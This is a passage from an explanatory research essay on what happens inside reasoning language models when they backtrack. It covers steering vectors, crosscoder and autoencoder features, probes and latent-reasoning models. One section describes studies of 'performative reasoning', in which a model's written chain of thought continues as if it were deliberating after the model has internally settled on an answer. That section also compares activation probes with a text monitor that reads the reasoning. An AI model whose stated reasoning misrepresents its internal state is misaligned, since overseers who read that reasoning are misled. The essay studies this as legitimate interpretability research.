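The best result came from pairing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. On the same 500 maths problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%, so the hybrid closed 21 points of the 23-point gap between the two models, or 91%. The hybrid steered only 12% of the tokens.

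This is weaker evidence for learning "when" than the 91% suggests. The hybrid also included a general vector, trained to make the base model's text resemble the reasoning model's, and that vector alone raised the score to 76.8%. Choosing the step at random, with the general vector still in place, gave 77.8%. Correct timing therefore accounted for 6.6 of the 21 points gained, just under a third. The hybrid also tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the continuation that the reasoning model found most likely, so the reasoning model influenced the wording as well as the timing.

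In July 2026 Venhoff and colleagues published a revised version that covers more models and uses a small network to set the steering strength. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled ones. For the two Llama models that Ward and colleagues had studied, the hybrid recovered −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% of the gap on three maths benchmarks, so it did no better than the base model.

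That failure is compatible with the steering result. Llama-3.1-8B may contain a signal useful for backtracking but be able to make little use of it, in which case distillation had to teach it how to backtrack as well as when. Or the researchers may simply have failed to find good vectors for this pair. The hybrid experiments also concern reasoning as a whole, and for the Llama pair the most common kinds of steered step were restating the question and doing arithmetic.

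The revised paper includes an example in which a steered base model changes course. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when a quadratic with coefficients a, b and c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. The steered Qwen model first got 1, wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", and tried specific values until it found 8, −8 and 1, which give the correct answer of 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. The researchers had trained the vectors on the output of a reasoning model, so the example shows that a base model can change course with help, but not how much of that ability came from the vectors.

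Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a small change can be enough. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a very small add-on for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on rollouts from DeepSeek-R1. For each weight matrix, the add-on learns one direction to read from and one to write to. It recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives on reasoning benchmarks. This fits the idea that the starting model already has most of what it needs. But the add-on changes every layer, so it could still create many new connections between existing representations. The starting model had also already received some training beyond its base version.

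I therefore think it's likely that reasoning models reuse base-model representations for at least some of the signals behind backtracking. The direct evidence comes from one pair of small models, and the distilled one learned to reason by imitation, so this evidence doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces backtracking in the same way.

### Causing a backtrack and predicting one

The direction does not seem to be the model's usual reason for backtracking, because it would then be strong before backtracks and weak elsewhere. Ward and colleagues measured it in unsteered rollouts and found it nearly everywhere. In one rollout, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, it was active across much of the text, including ordinary sentences about corners and graphs. They also found backtracks where the direction was absent, and places where it was present but the model carried on.

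A signal this common predicts backtracking poorly because backtracks are rare. GPT-4o labelled fewer than 2% of the sentences in these rollouts as backtracking. Suppose that 20 sentences in 1,000 are backtracks, and that the direction is active before 16 of them and before half of the other 980. It would then be active before 506 sentences, and only 16 of those, about 3%, would be backtracks.

It may seem odd that a direction can reliably cause backtracking and barely predict it. The reason is that steering can push the activation much further than it would normally go. As an invented example, let p be the strength of the direction and suppose that

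log-odds of backtracking = −4 + 0.5p

If p normally varies between −1 and 1, the probability of backtracking varies between 1.1% and 2.9%, so p is of little use for predicting what the model will do next. If we raise p from 0 to 8, the probability becomes 50%. The direction causally affects backtracking in both cases, but in ordinary text the outcome depends mostly on other things.

The vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues take this as a hint that the model combines several signals, including theirs. That may be right, and it would explain the backtracks where the direction is absent. But small strengths would also have little effect in the example above, which has only one signal, since increasing p from 0 to 1 raises the probability only from 1.8% to 2.9%.

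The method also limits what the vector could explain. Averaging over hundreds of backtracks keeps what they have in common and removes the details of each one. The vector therefore can't show that the model is about to recheck −3980 − 26 because of the minus sign, even if that information was in the activations at the time. At best it could represent a general condition such as doubt. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they don't know what concept the vector represents, or whether it represents a single concept. They tested "uncertainty", with inconclusive results.

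Uncertainty about the next word rises only slightly before backtracking. Yan and colleagues measured this in the same distilled Llama model using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Across about 50,000 pairs of consecutive steps, average entropy was 0.73 just before a reflective step and 0.60 before other steps. The two groups overlap heavily. If both follow bell curves, entropy would predict a coming reflection with an AUROC of only about 0.61, and question difficulty could account for some of that predictive power.

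Steering has also worked in other models. Yan and colleagues computed a reflection direction from activations at the start of each reflective step and added it to the distilled Llama model, a distilled Qwen model and QwQ-32B. On grade-school maths problems, responses became 124%, 185% and 52% longer, respectively, while accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* found that a direction for stated confidence also changes how likely three 32B models are to write a backtracking word. Both studies took their directions from the reasoning models themselves, so they are stronger evidence that steering works than that reasoning models reuse base-model representations.

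If several signals combine to trigger a backtrack, a method that learns many directions at once is more likely to separate them. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) tried this with crosscoder features from the same two Llama models.

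## The internal features active just before the word "wait"

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders learn thousands of features at once, and researchers can then measure which features raise or lower the probability of "wait".

### Learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few directions out of a long list. For an activation x, it computes

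f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f contains the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction v of one feature, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises the use of features, which leaves most strengths at zero.

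Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), all of length 1. The activation (4, 3) is 4 times the first plus 3 times the second, for a total strength of 7. It is also 5 times the third, for a total of 5, so the penalty is smaller when the third feature is used alone. People or another language model label that feature by reading the passages where it is most active, and the label can be wrong.

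Real dictionaries are much larger. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on activations from the distilled Llama model, each made up of 4,096 numbers. On average, 85 features were active at once, and together they explained 84% of the variance in the activations.

A crosscoder does the same for several layers or models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they called a preliminary note. If a base model B and a reasoning model R read the same text, the crosscoder computes one set of strengths from both activations:

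f = ReLU(W_encᴮ aᴮ + W_encᴿ aᴿ + b_enc)

The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from f with a separate decoder. A feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one per model. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, only the reasoning model uses the feature. Interpreting such features requires some caution, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings.

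### Scoring features by their effect on "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues trained crosscoders on Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled reasoning version. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features, and the main one covered layer 15 of 32. The researchers took several hundred passages from the distilled model's rollouts and cut each one just before a "wait", so that the last activation came from a moment when the model had not yet written the word. For each passage x they measured

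M(x) = Σ p(y | x)

where y runs over four spellings of "wait" and p is the reasoning model's probability for the next token.

The direct way to measure what feature j contributes is to ablate it, which means setting its strength to zero and running the rest of the model again:

mⱼ(x) = M(x) − M(x with fⱼ = 0)

If the probability of "wait" is 0.30 normally and 0.22 without the feature, then mⱼ is 0.08. A negative mⱼ means that the feature was holding "wait" back. Doing this for every feature would take 32,769 runs per passage, so the researchers used an approximation:

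m̂ⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) · (vⱼ · g)

Here g is the gradient of M, and one backward pass through the model computes it for all features at once. If vⱼ = (3, 1) and g = (0.01, 0.02), each unit of the feature adds about 0.05 to M, so at strength 2 the feature contributes about 0.10. The true contribution might be 0.08, because the approximation treats a curve as a straight line. The approximation is least reliable for strong features, because removing them moves the activation furthest.

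The researchers averaged these scores over the passages and kept the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. The bottom 50 are therefore the features that most strongly suppress "wait", not ones that have nothing to do with it. (The conference version of the paper uses the logarithm of M and adds up contributions over several tokens.)

This method improves on a difference of means because it selects features by their estimated effect on what the model does next. But every passage in the set ends just before a "wait". A feature that adds 0.08 there may add just as much when the model commits to a proposed answer. If it does, it can't explain why the model backtracked at one proposal and not at another.

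The top features were most active on the words "wait" and "But". When the researchers inserted these features into an unrelated prompt, the next token tended to be "wait". The bottom features had no such common output. Feature 1565 was active on the full stop at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and feature 32252 on final answers in maths problems. If Qwen has similar features, both were probably active at "the final result should be −4006.", where they would have made "Wait" less likely. A full explanation of that turn would have to include why Qwen produced "Wait" anyway.

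Both lists contained many features that the two models share, which fits the evidence that reasoning training reuses existing representations. None of the top features were exclusive to the base model. The bottom list had more features exclusive to the reasoning model than the top list, so training may have taught the model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it.

### What the features do when steered

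To see what the features do, Troitskii and colleagues added them one at a time to the reasoning model's activations at layer 15, starting at the token before the first "wait". They tried all 100 features at ten strengths, but only on one prompt, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. With no feature added, the model wrote "Wait" and then checked whether it could avoid using 2.

Many of the top features produced only "WaitWait…" when added and removed the word when subtracted. The researchers' best guess is that these features "literally contribute to the wait tokens". With feature 31748, also from the top list, the output instead described remembering a question about "the Goldlerian Numbers", which don't exist, or switched to news about the US government.

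The bottom features produced more recognisable behaviour. Feature 744 made the model say it should go back to the beginning and try a different approach. Feature 188 made it write "I don't know" over and over. Feature 25929 made it conclude with "I think this is the answer", while subtracting the same feature made it write "Is there another possibility?" and look for one.

Using "wait" as the target can miss backtracking that is worded differently. Feature 744 was among the strongest suppressors of the word, yet steering with it made the model write "Let me get back to the main point" and propose starting over. The bottom list is therefore not simply a list of reasons to carry on.

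The steering was also very strong, which probably caused some of the repetition. At strength α, the added vector is α times as long as the activation, so at 1.5 it is larger than the result of everything the model had computed up to that layer. Adding the top features even delayed the first "wait" slightly on average, the opposite of the expected effect, which the researchers attribute to oversteering.

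They then tested four features on 100 problems from MATH500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. The unsteered model had written "wait" on all 100 and solved 81. This time they steered only the first 100 tokens, at strength 1.5, because steering the whole response damaged the text.

| Feature | List | Behaviour on the primes prompt | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% | – |
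| 188 | Bottom | Expressing uncertainty | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Bottom | Restarting | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Bottom | Concluding | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Top | Recalling irrelevant knowledge | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the 20-point fall for feature 31748 is too large for that. It shows that the feature can disrupt the model, but not that it normally contributes to good or bad backtracking, especially as the first 100 tokens of a response usually contain little to go back to. The "concluding" feature made responses longer, which casts doubt on its label. Without a run using a random direction of the same magnitude, we also can't rule out that some of the extra text is the model recovering from the disturbance, as may have happened when Ward and colleagues added noise.

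### Features active around reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues studied the same distilled model but selected features by where they are active, not by their effect on the next token. They compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used much more often and that seemed to indicate reasoning. Their ReasonScore measures how far a feature concentrates its activity around those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after:

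ReasonScoreᵢ = rᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − oᵢ

Here rᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, and oᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, Hᵢ is 1 and the score is 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.3%. If it responds to only one of them, Hᵢ is 0 and the score is −0.1%. The formula therefore gives low scores to features that detect only "wait", while the attribution method can rank such features at the top.

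The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They added each at twice its maximum normal strength and chose ten for a full evaluation, nine of them because they had improved accuracy on MATH500. Seven of the ten gave fairly consistent gains. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a feature labelled as uncertainty raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems. Four problems is a small margin, given that this was the best result from ten features. On MATH500 the largest gain was 2.2 points, and the researchers had picked the features partly on the same problems.

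Amplifying the feature with the largest AIME gain made responses slightly shorter, while amplifying another lengthened them by 14% to 21%. So amplifying "reasoning" features doesn't simply make the model reason for longer. The experiments didn't measure how often the model changed course.

Galichin and colleagues also report that the features emerge only with reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the base model and found none of the 46 features in it. After they trained the autoencoder further on reasoning text, 4% appeared, and when they used both reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51% to 60% did. These results seem to conflict with the steering direction that Ward and colleagues derived from the base model, but the test is rather insensitive. A feature counts as present only if some direction in the new dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. At least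 40% of the features were missing even with reasoning text and the reasoning model, when all of them should have been present. A feature's absence from the base model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks the information.

### Whether the features track reasoning or its vocabulary

A feature that is active around "wait", "perhaps" and "however" might represent doubt or just a style of writing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted into the ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, these insertions activated 45% to 90% of the features. For Galichin and colleagues' own dictionary,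 which was among those tested, the figures were 77% and 59% on two datasets.

For features that passed this test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples. Some were passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. Gemini found counterexamples for all 248 features tested, so Ma and colleagues classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

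That result is less damning than it sounds, because the model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and a feature can be informative without being perfect. The candidates were also features for reasoning in general, not the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had chosen by hand. But the first test is hard to dismiss, and Ma and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why sparse autoencoders would favour words. Suppose reasoning adds 2 units along a "wait" direction and another 2 units of varied content, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions so that each gets 0.2. If the sparsity penalty removes any strength below 0.5, the autoencoder keeps the word and loses all the varied content, although the two were equally large.

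Larger units of text may help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. When they removed cue words from passages that described backtracking, features learned from single tokens detected under 5% of the passages, while the best passage-level features detected 66%. Such a feature can detect backtracking in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" even though it doesn't contain "wait". But the average includes the change of plan itself, so the feature identifies a backtrack that has already happened and can't explain why one is about to happen.

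A token's activation may still encode more than the token itself. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided chains of thought into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer, and compared identical tokens across operations. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the activations for a given token were mixed together, but in the middle-to-late layers they separated by operation. The signal distinguishing operations weakened when the researchers stopped the first token of an operation from attending to the previous 30 tokens, so some of it comes from the preceding context. Similarly, the full stop after "−4006" could have a different activation from one in the middle of a calculation, and features at that position could reflect more than punctuation.

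Backtracking wasn't among the eight operations, because Jeong and colleagues consider it a pattern that can span several steps. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations identified operations with an average AUROC of 0.94, against 0.85 for a classifier that only counted the words in each passage. But GPT-5 had assigned the correct labels by reading the text, so this gap doesn't show that the activations contain information about the operations that the text lacks.

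### From a list of features to a reason for one turn

The attribution formula estimates how the probability of "wait" would change if something in the model were different, which is the right thing to measure. It also works on a single passage. Applied to the −4006 turn, it might show that a feature active on "But" added 0.12 to the probability of "Wait" and a feature for final answers subtracted 0.08. That would explain this turn better than the averaged lists, which cover several hundred others.

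It would still leave out most of what we want to know, such as whether the model doubts the minus sign or an earlier bracket. To find out why the "But" feature was active, we would have to trace it back through earlier layers and tokens, which Troitskii and colleagues leave to future work. A change of course may also depend on a combination that no single feature captures. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a strategy that coordinates several reasoning steps is hard to break down into individual directions.

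A more useful list of features would come from comparing proposals that lead to backtracking with proposals that lead to commitment on the same problem. It would also need a target other than the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how well the word indicates an error in an OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning. At the end of training, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 25.4% of passages with no inserted error. It was clearly more common after passages with an inserted error, and training had widened the gap, so features that promote "wait" may partly reflect a response to mistakes.

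When the experimenters inserted "Wait," after a correct step, the model changed the value it had computed no more often than when they inserted the neutral word "Next,". A feature that only makes the model write "wait" would therefore probably not change its answer.

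## Whether the answer the model holds changes when it backtracks

When Qwen wrote "Wait" after −4006, it may have been reconsidering its answer, or it may have already settled on −4006 and written out a verification anyway. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) uses the term "performative reasoning" for text in which a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To tell whether backtracking is performative, researchers need to know which answer the model would give before and after it.

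### Reading the answer partway through

The most direct method is forced answering. Researchers cut the chain of thought short, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer, and see what the model writes next. If we cut the −4006 rollout at the full stop, Qwen would almost certainly answer −4006. Kang and colleagues cut rollouts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at a candidate answer and had the models give a final answer. It differed from the candidate in under 0.5% of cases, though they used only rollouts that stated the correct answer more than six times.

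A forced answer is harder to interpret in the middle of a calculation. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three versions of a 7B Olmo-3 model add four-digit and six-digit numbers, and forced an answer after each step. The models could often give the right sum straight from the question, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. This drop doesn't show that the answer the models held had changed, because a model that has just written "carry over 1" may give the number it is working on instead of the sum.

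A probe avoids the interruption. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. From the activations up to any point in the reasoning, the probe predicts whether the model will finally choose A, B, C or D. It first takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. In simplified form,

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

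p = softmax(W Σₜ aₜhₜ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t, aₜ is its weight, and p contains the four probabilities. Training sets q, which picks out the informative tokens, and W, which turns their average into an answer.

On R1, this attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over positions in the chain of thought, while a linear probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time, barely above chance. The model's answer is therefore not easy to read at every token, which is a problem for any method that uses only the activation just before "Wait".

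A forced answer is the answer the model would give if it had to stop now, whereas the probe is trained to predict the model's final answer. Suppose R1 leans towards A at step 10 and settles on B at step 40. The correct label at step 10 is B, so a perfect probe would predict B throughout and miss the change. Real probes are imperfect, and their predictions do change during the reasoning, but a steady prediction doesn't prove that the model held one answer all along.

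### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe and the forced answer with a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and reported the answer the model had indicated, if any. They used MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

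The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Model size also matters. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy for the smallest distilled model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may have to work out questions that R1 can answer from memory.

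Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question and to give no answer when in doubt, so the gap measures how long the model takes to state its answer. It doesn't show that activations reveal more than a good reader could work out, because a capable reader allowed to solve the question would also get many MMLU answers right before the reasoning began.

Two of R1's responses illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave one option over 90% from the beginning, and its prediction never changed. The other question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the syntax differs between the versions and corrected itself, and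 the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

### Whether turns and shifts coincide

We would hope to see the pattern in the Python example at every genuine backtrack, but it is much less regular across many responses. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark three kinds of turn: backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

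| Model, on MMLU-Redux | Turns per 100 steps, confident throughout | Turns per 100 steps, other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. These figures support a weaker claim, since the confident responses still contained turns at about half the rate of the others. The comparison is also across different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

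A better test is whether a turn and a shift occur close together in the same response. The researchers counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two consecutive paragraphs, then looked for turns in a window of the next ten paragraphs. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations appeared in 59% of windows with a shift and 35% of those without. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS, and the results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold. Even a consistent result would have left some doubt, because a fall from 95% to 70% counts as a shift even when the leading answer stays the same.

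In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open-weight models with 14 to 26 billion parameters answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science questions. In most rollouts, the probability of the final answer jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary, and the model usually keeps writing long after it. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

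Most real changes of answer happen before that point. Many rollouts reached one or more other answers with high confidence and later dropped them, and these rollouts were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the models still hedged and rechecked, but the forced answer hardly ever changed. The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and cut off the reasoning after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they left the reasoning up to the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95%.

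Scalena and colleagues left out rollouts in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence only a little. The amount of text after the boundary is more striking because reasoning had clearly mattered in the rollouts they kept. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar pattern. Across nine models, the internal answer and the written one arrived together on only 61.9% of steps, and in the most common mismatch, the written reasoning continued after the model had settled on an answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning at such a step, the final answer stayed right or improved more often than when they cut it at a comparable step elsewhere.

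The −4006 turn comes after a complete and correct proposal, so it probably belongs to this later stretch of text. Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish temporary guesses from final ones. On MATH500, it detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's rollouts, but in only 62% of Gemma's. Such a probe, applied to the activations before a "Wait", could help predict whether the turn will change the answer, but it would not explain why the model turns.

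### Whether activations show that an answer is right

A model might check an answer because its activations indicate that the answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations contain this information. Their probe predicts whether the current answer is correct, but not what the answer is. They used five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B on three sets of maths problems and one set of logic puzzles.

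The researchers split each chain of thought wherever the model wrote "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" or a similar phrase. Another language model extracted the answer from each piece and checked it against the correct answer. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the last token of each piece. Since the next piece begins with a word such as "wait", most of these activations come from just before a change of course, which makes the experiment especially relevant here.

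The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7. For the distilled 8B Llama model it was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The highest AUROC, over 0.9, came from the 32B Qwen model on AIME, but that test contained only 104 answers from 25 problems. A linear probe often worked as well as a small network. The probes were also well calibrated on problems like those they were trained on, where about 80% of the answers they scored near 0.8 were right. A probe trained on one set of maths problems usually transferred to another, but the maths probes did badly on logic.

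Some of this information was available before the model wrote the answer. A tenth of the way through a piece, the probe was about 65% accurate at predicting whether the answer would be right, and its accuracy rose to 79% by the end. Those levels are unimpressive, since always guessing "right" would have been about 77% accurate. The rise is more informative because it suggests that evidence accumulates as the model works.

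Zhang and colleagues then stopped the 8B model as soon as the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. The model was therefore checking many answers that the probe, using the model's activations, already scored as very likely right. Low confidence can't explain those checks unless it concerned something the probe doesn't measure.

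The probe may also be detecting how easy a problem is rather than whether the answer is correct. The researchers pooled answers from many problems, and a model is right more often on easy ones, so a probe that recognised easy problems would also do well. Linking the probe's score to backtracking would again require comparing cases within the same problem.

### Backtracking without words

Some models do their extra thinking without writing anything, which removes the question of whether the text is display. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its activations through the same four layers again and again before it produces a token. If R is that block of layers and C is the final part of the model, which turns activations into a prediction, then

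hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁)

pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

The number of passes varied at random during training, so C learned to work after any of them. pᵢ is therefore the prediction Huginn would give if it stopped after pass i. Researchers can follow Huginn's answer from pass to pass without training a probe or interrupting a half-written calculation.

Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, each in 25 different orders, and recorded its prediction after each of 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, but a different answer later led for at least three and was the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are, Huginn first ranked "fish" highest and later "echinoderm".

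Backtracks occurred in 32% of instances. This figure can't be compared with how often "Wait" appears in written reasoning, because this definition counts a backtrack only when the answer changes. It would exclude a silent equivalent of the −4006 check, in which the model confirms the answer it already had.

In 72% of backtracks, the answer Huginn abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper gives the chance rate as 25%. The second-closest wrong option accounted for 22% and the least similar for 6%. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no cases where Huginn abandoned the correct answer. Cui and Ye may have excluded such cases, which would make the chance rate one in three. The 72% is far above either rate and fits their interpretation that Huginn starts with a superficial match and then corrects it, although part of the pattern may only reflect which wrong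 answers Huginn tends to choose first.

Huginn ended on the correct answer in 52% of backtracks. The paper also reports "34% higher accuracy" for instances with a backtrack, without saying whether this is relative or in percentage points. If backtracking instances were right 52% of the time, the two readings imply the following accuracy for the rest:

- In percentage points: 52 − 34 = 18%
- Relative: 52 / 1.34 ≈ 39%

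Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first reading would mean Huginn did worse than chance whenever it didn't backtrack. The relative reading, which makes the advantage about 13 points, is much more plausible.

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn is more accurate because it revises its answers. Their comparison of instances with and without a backtrack doesn't establish that, because the two groups may involve different questions. A direct test would count how often a backtrack turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse.

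Other work on the same model is less encouraging. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and did not find that the intermediate result, 6, emerged before the final 7. On grade-school maths problems, increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, whereas writing out the reasoning gave at least 24.9%. They also found that what can be read from Huginn's activations depends heavily on the layer and the decoding method. This is less of a problem for Cui and Ye, who decoded the output of the whole repeated block with the model's own final layers, a combination that also gave sensible results in Lu and colleagues' tests.

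So Huginn can change its answer between passes, but there is little sign that it works through a problem in steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* likewise found that the activations of other latent methods can hold several possibilities at once without carrying out a structured search.

### Why a changed answer doesn't give the reason

If the model's answer changes when it backtracks, the backtracking was more than show. But the change doesn't show why the model backtracked, because it comes after the model has started to reconsider and can follow from any of the possible causes. Suppose Qwen had found a lost minus sign while checking −4006 and changed its answer. It might have started the check because it doubted the sign, or because it always checks after "the final result should be" and happened to find a mistake this time. In both cases, it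 would have had the same answer before the check and the same corrected answer after it.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro took a small Qwen model's responses to maths problems, added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and had the model try again. Out of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Some of those changes would have happened in any second attempt. Because the researchers prompted every reconsideration, the changes of answer could not reveal an internal reason for reconsidering.

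A shift that comes before the "Wait" would be better evidence, since it could be a cause. But both might result from something earlier, such as a sentence that contradicts the current answer. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the internal answer and see whether the model backtracks more or less often. Dalton's experiments suggest this may be difficult. His probes could detect from activations whether a column of an addition received a carry, but when he replaced activations with ones from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never produced the sum that the change should have led to.

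With Huginn, it is easier to change the question. Cui and Ye also ran a version in which the wrong options were obviously unrelated, and Huginn's predictions settled sooner. The original version took 54% more passes to settle, so the easy version took about 35% fewer, not the 54% given in the abstract. If backtracks also became rarer in the easy version, that would be good evidence that tempting wrong answers cause them.

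An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model backtracked only for show, either. The probability of −4006 could fall from 95% to 60%, trigger a check and then recover, with −4006 remaining the leading answer throughout. To detect this doubt, researchers have to measure the model's confidence or its prediction of how well it will do, as well as which answer it holds.

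## A direction that tracks whether the model expects to succeed

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B keeps an estimate of how likely its current approach is to reach the goal. Qwen3-8B is a smaller relative of the model that wrote "Wait" after −4006.

They call this likelihood value, a term from reinforcement learning. There, the value of a state s is the total reward a learner can expect from that point on:

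V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the value is simply the probability of getting the answer right. So if 70 of 100 continuations from some point in a chain of thought end correctly, the value there is 0.7. This applies even before the model has proposed an answer, for example while it is still choosing a method.

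The model's estimate can differ from its actual chance of success. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured this chance for a small distilled model by sampling continuations from partial chains of thought. In rollouts that ended correctly, most self-corrections changed the success rate only slightly, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it. So even if a low estimate makes a model backtrack, backtracking often does little to improve its chance of success.

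### Building the axis from a guessing game

To find the direction, Jiang and colleagues used 300 conversations that give the model clear evidence of how well it is doing. In these conversations, a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule that stays the same throughout. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and after each one the user replies only +1 or −1.

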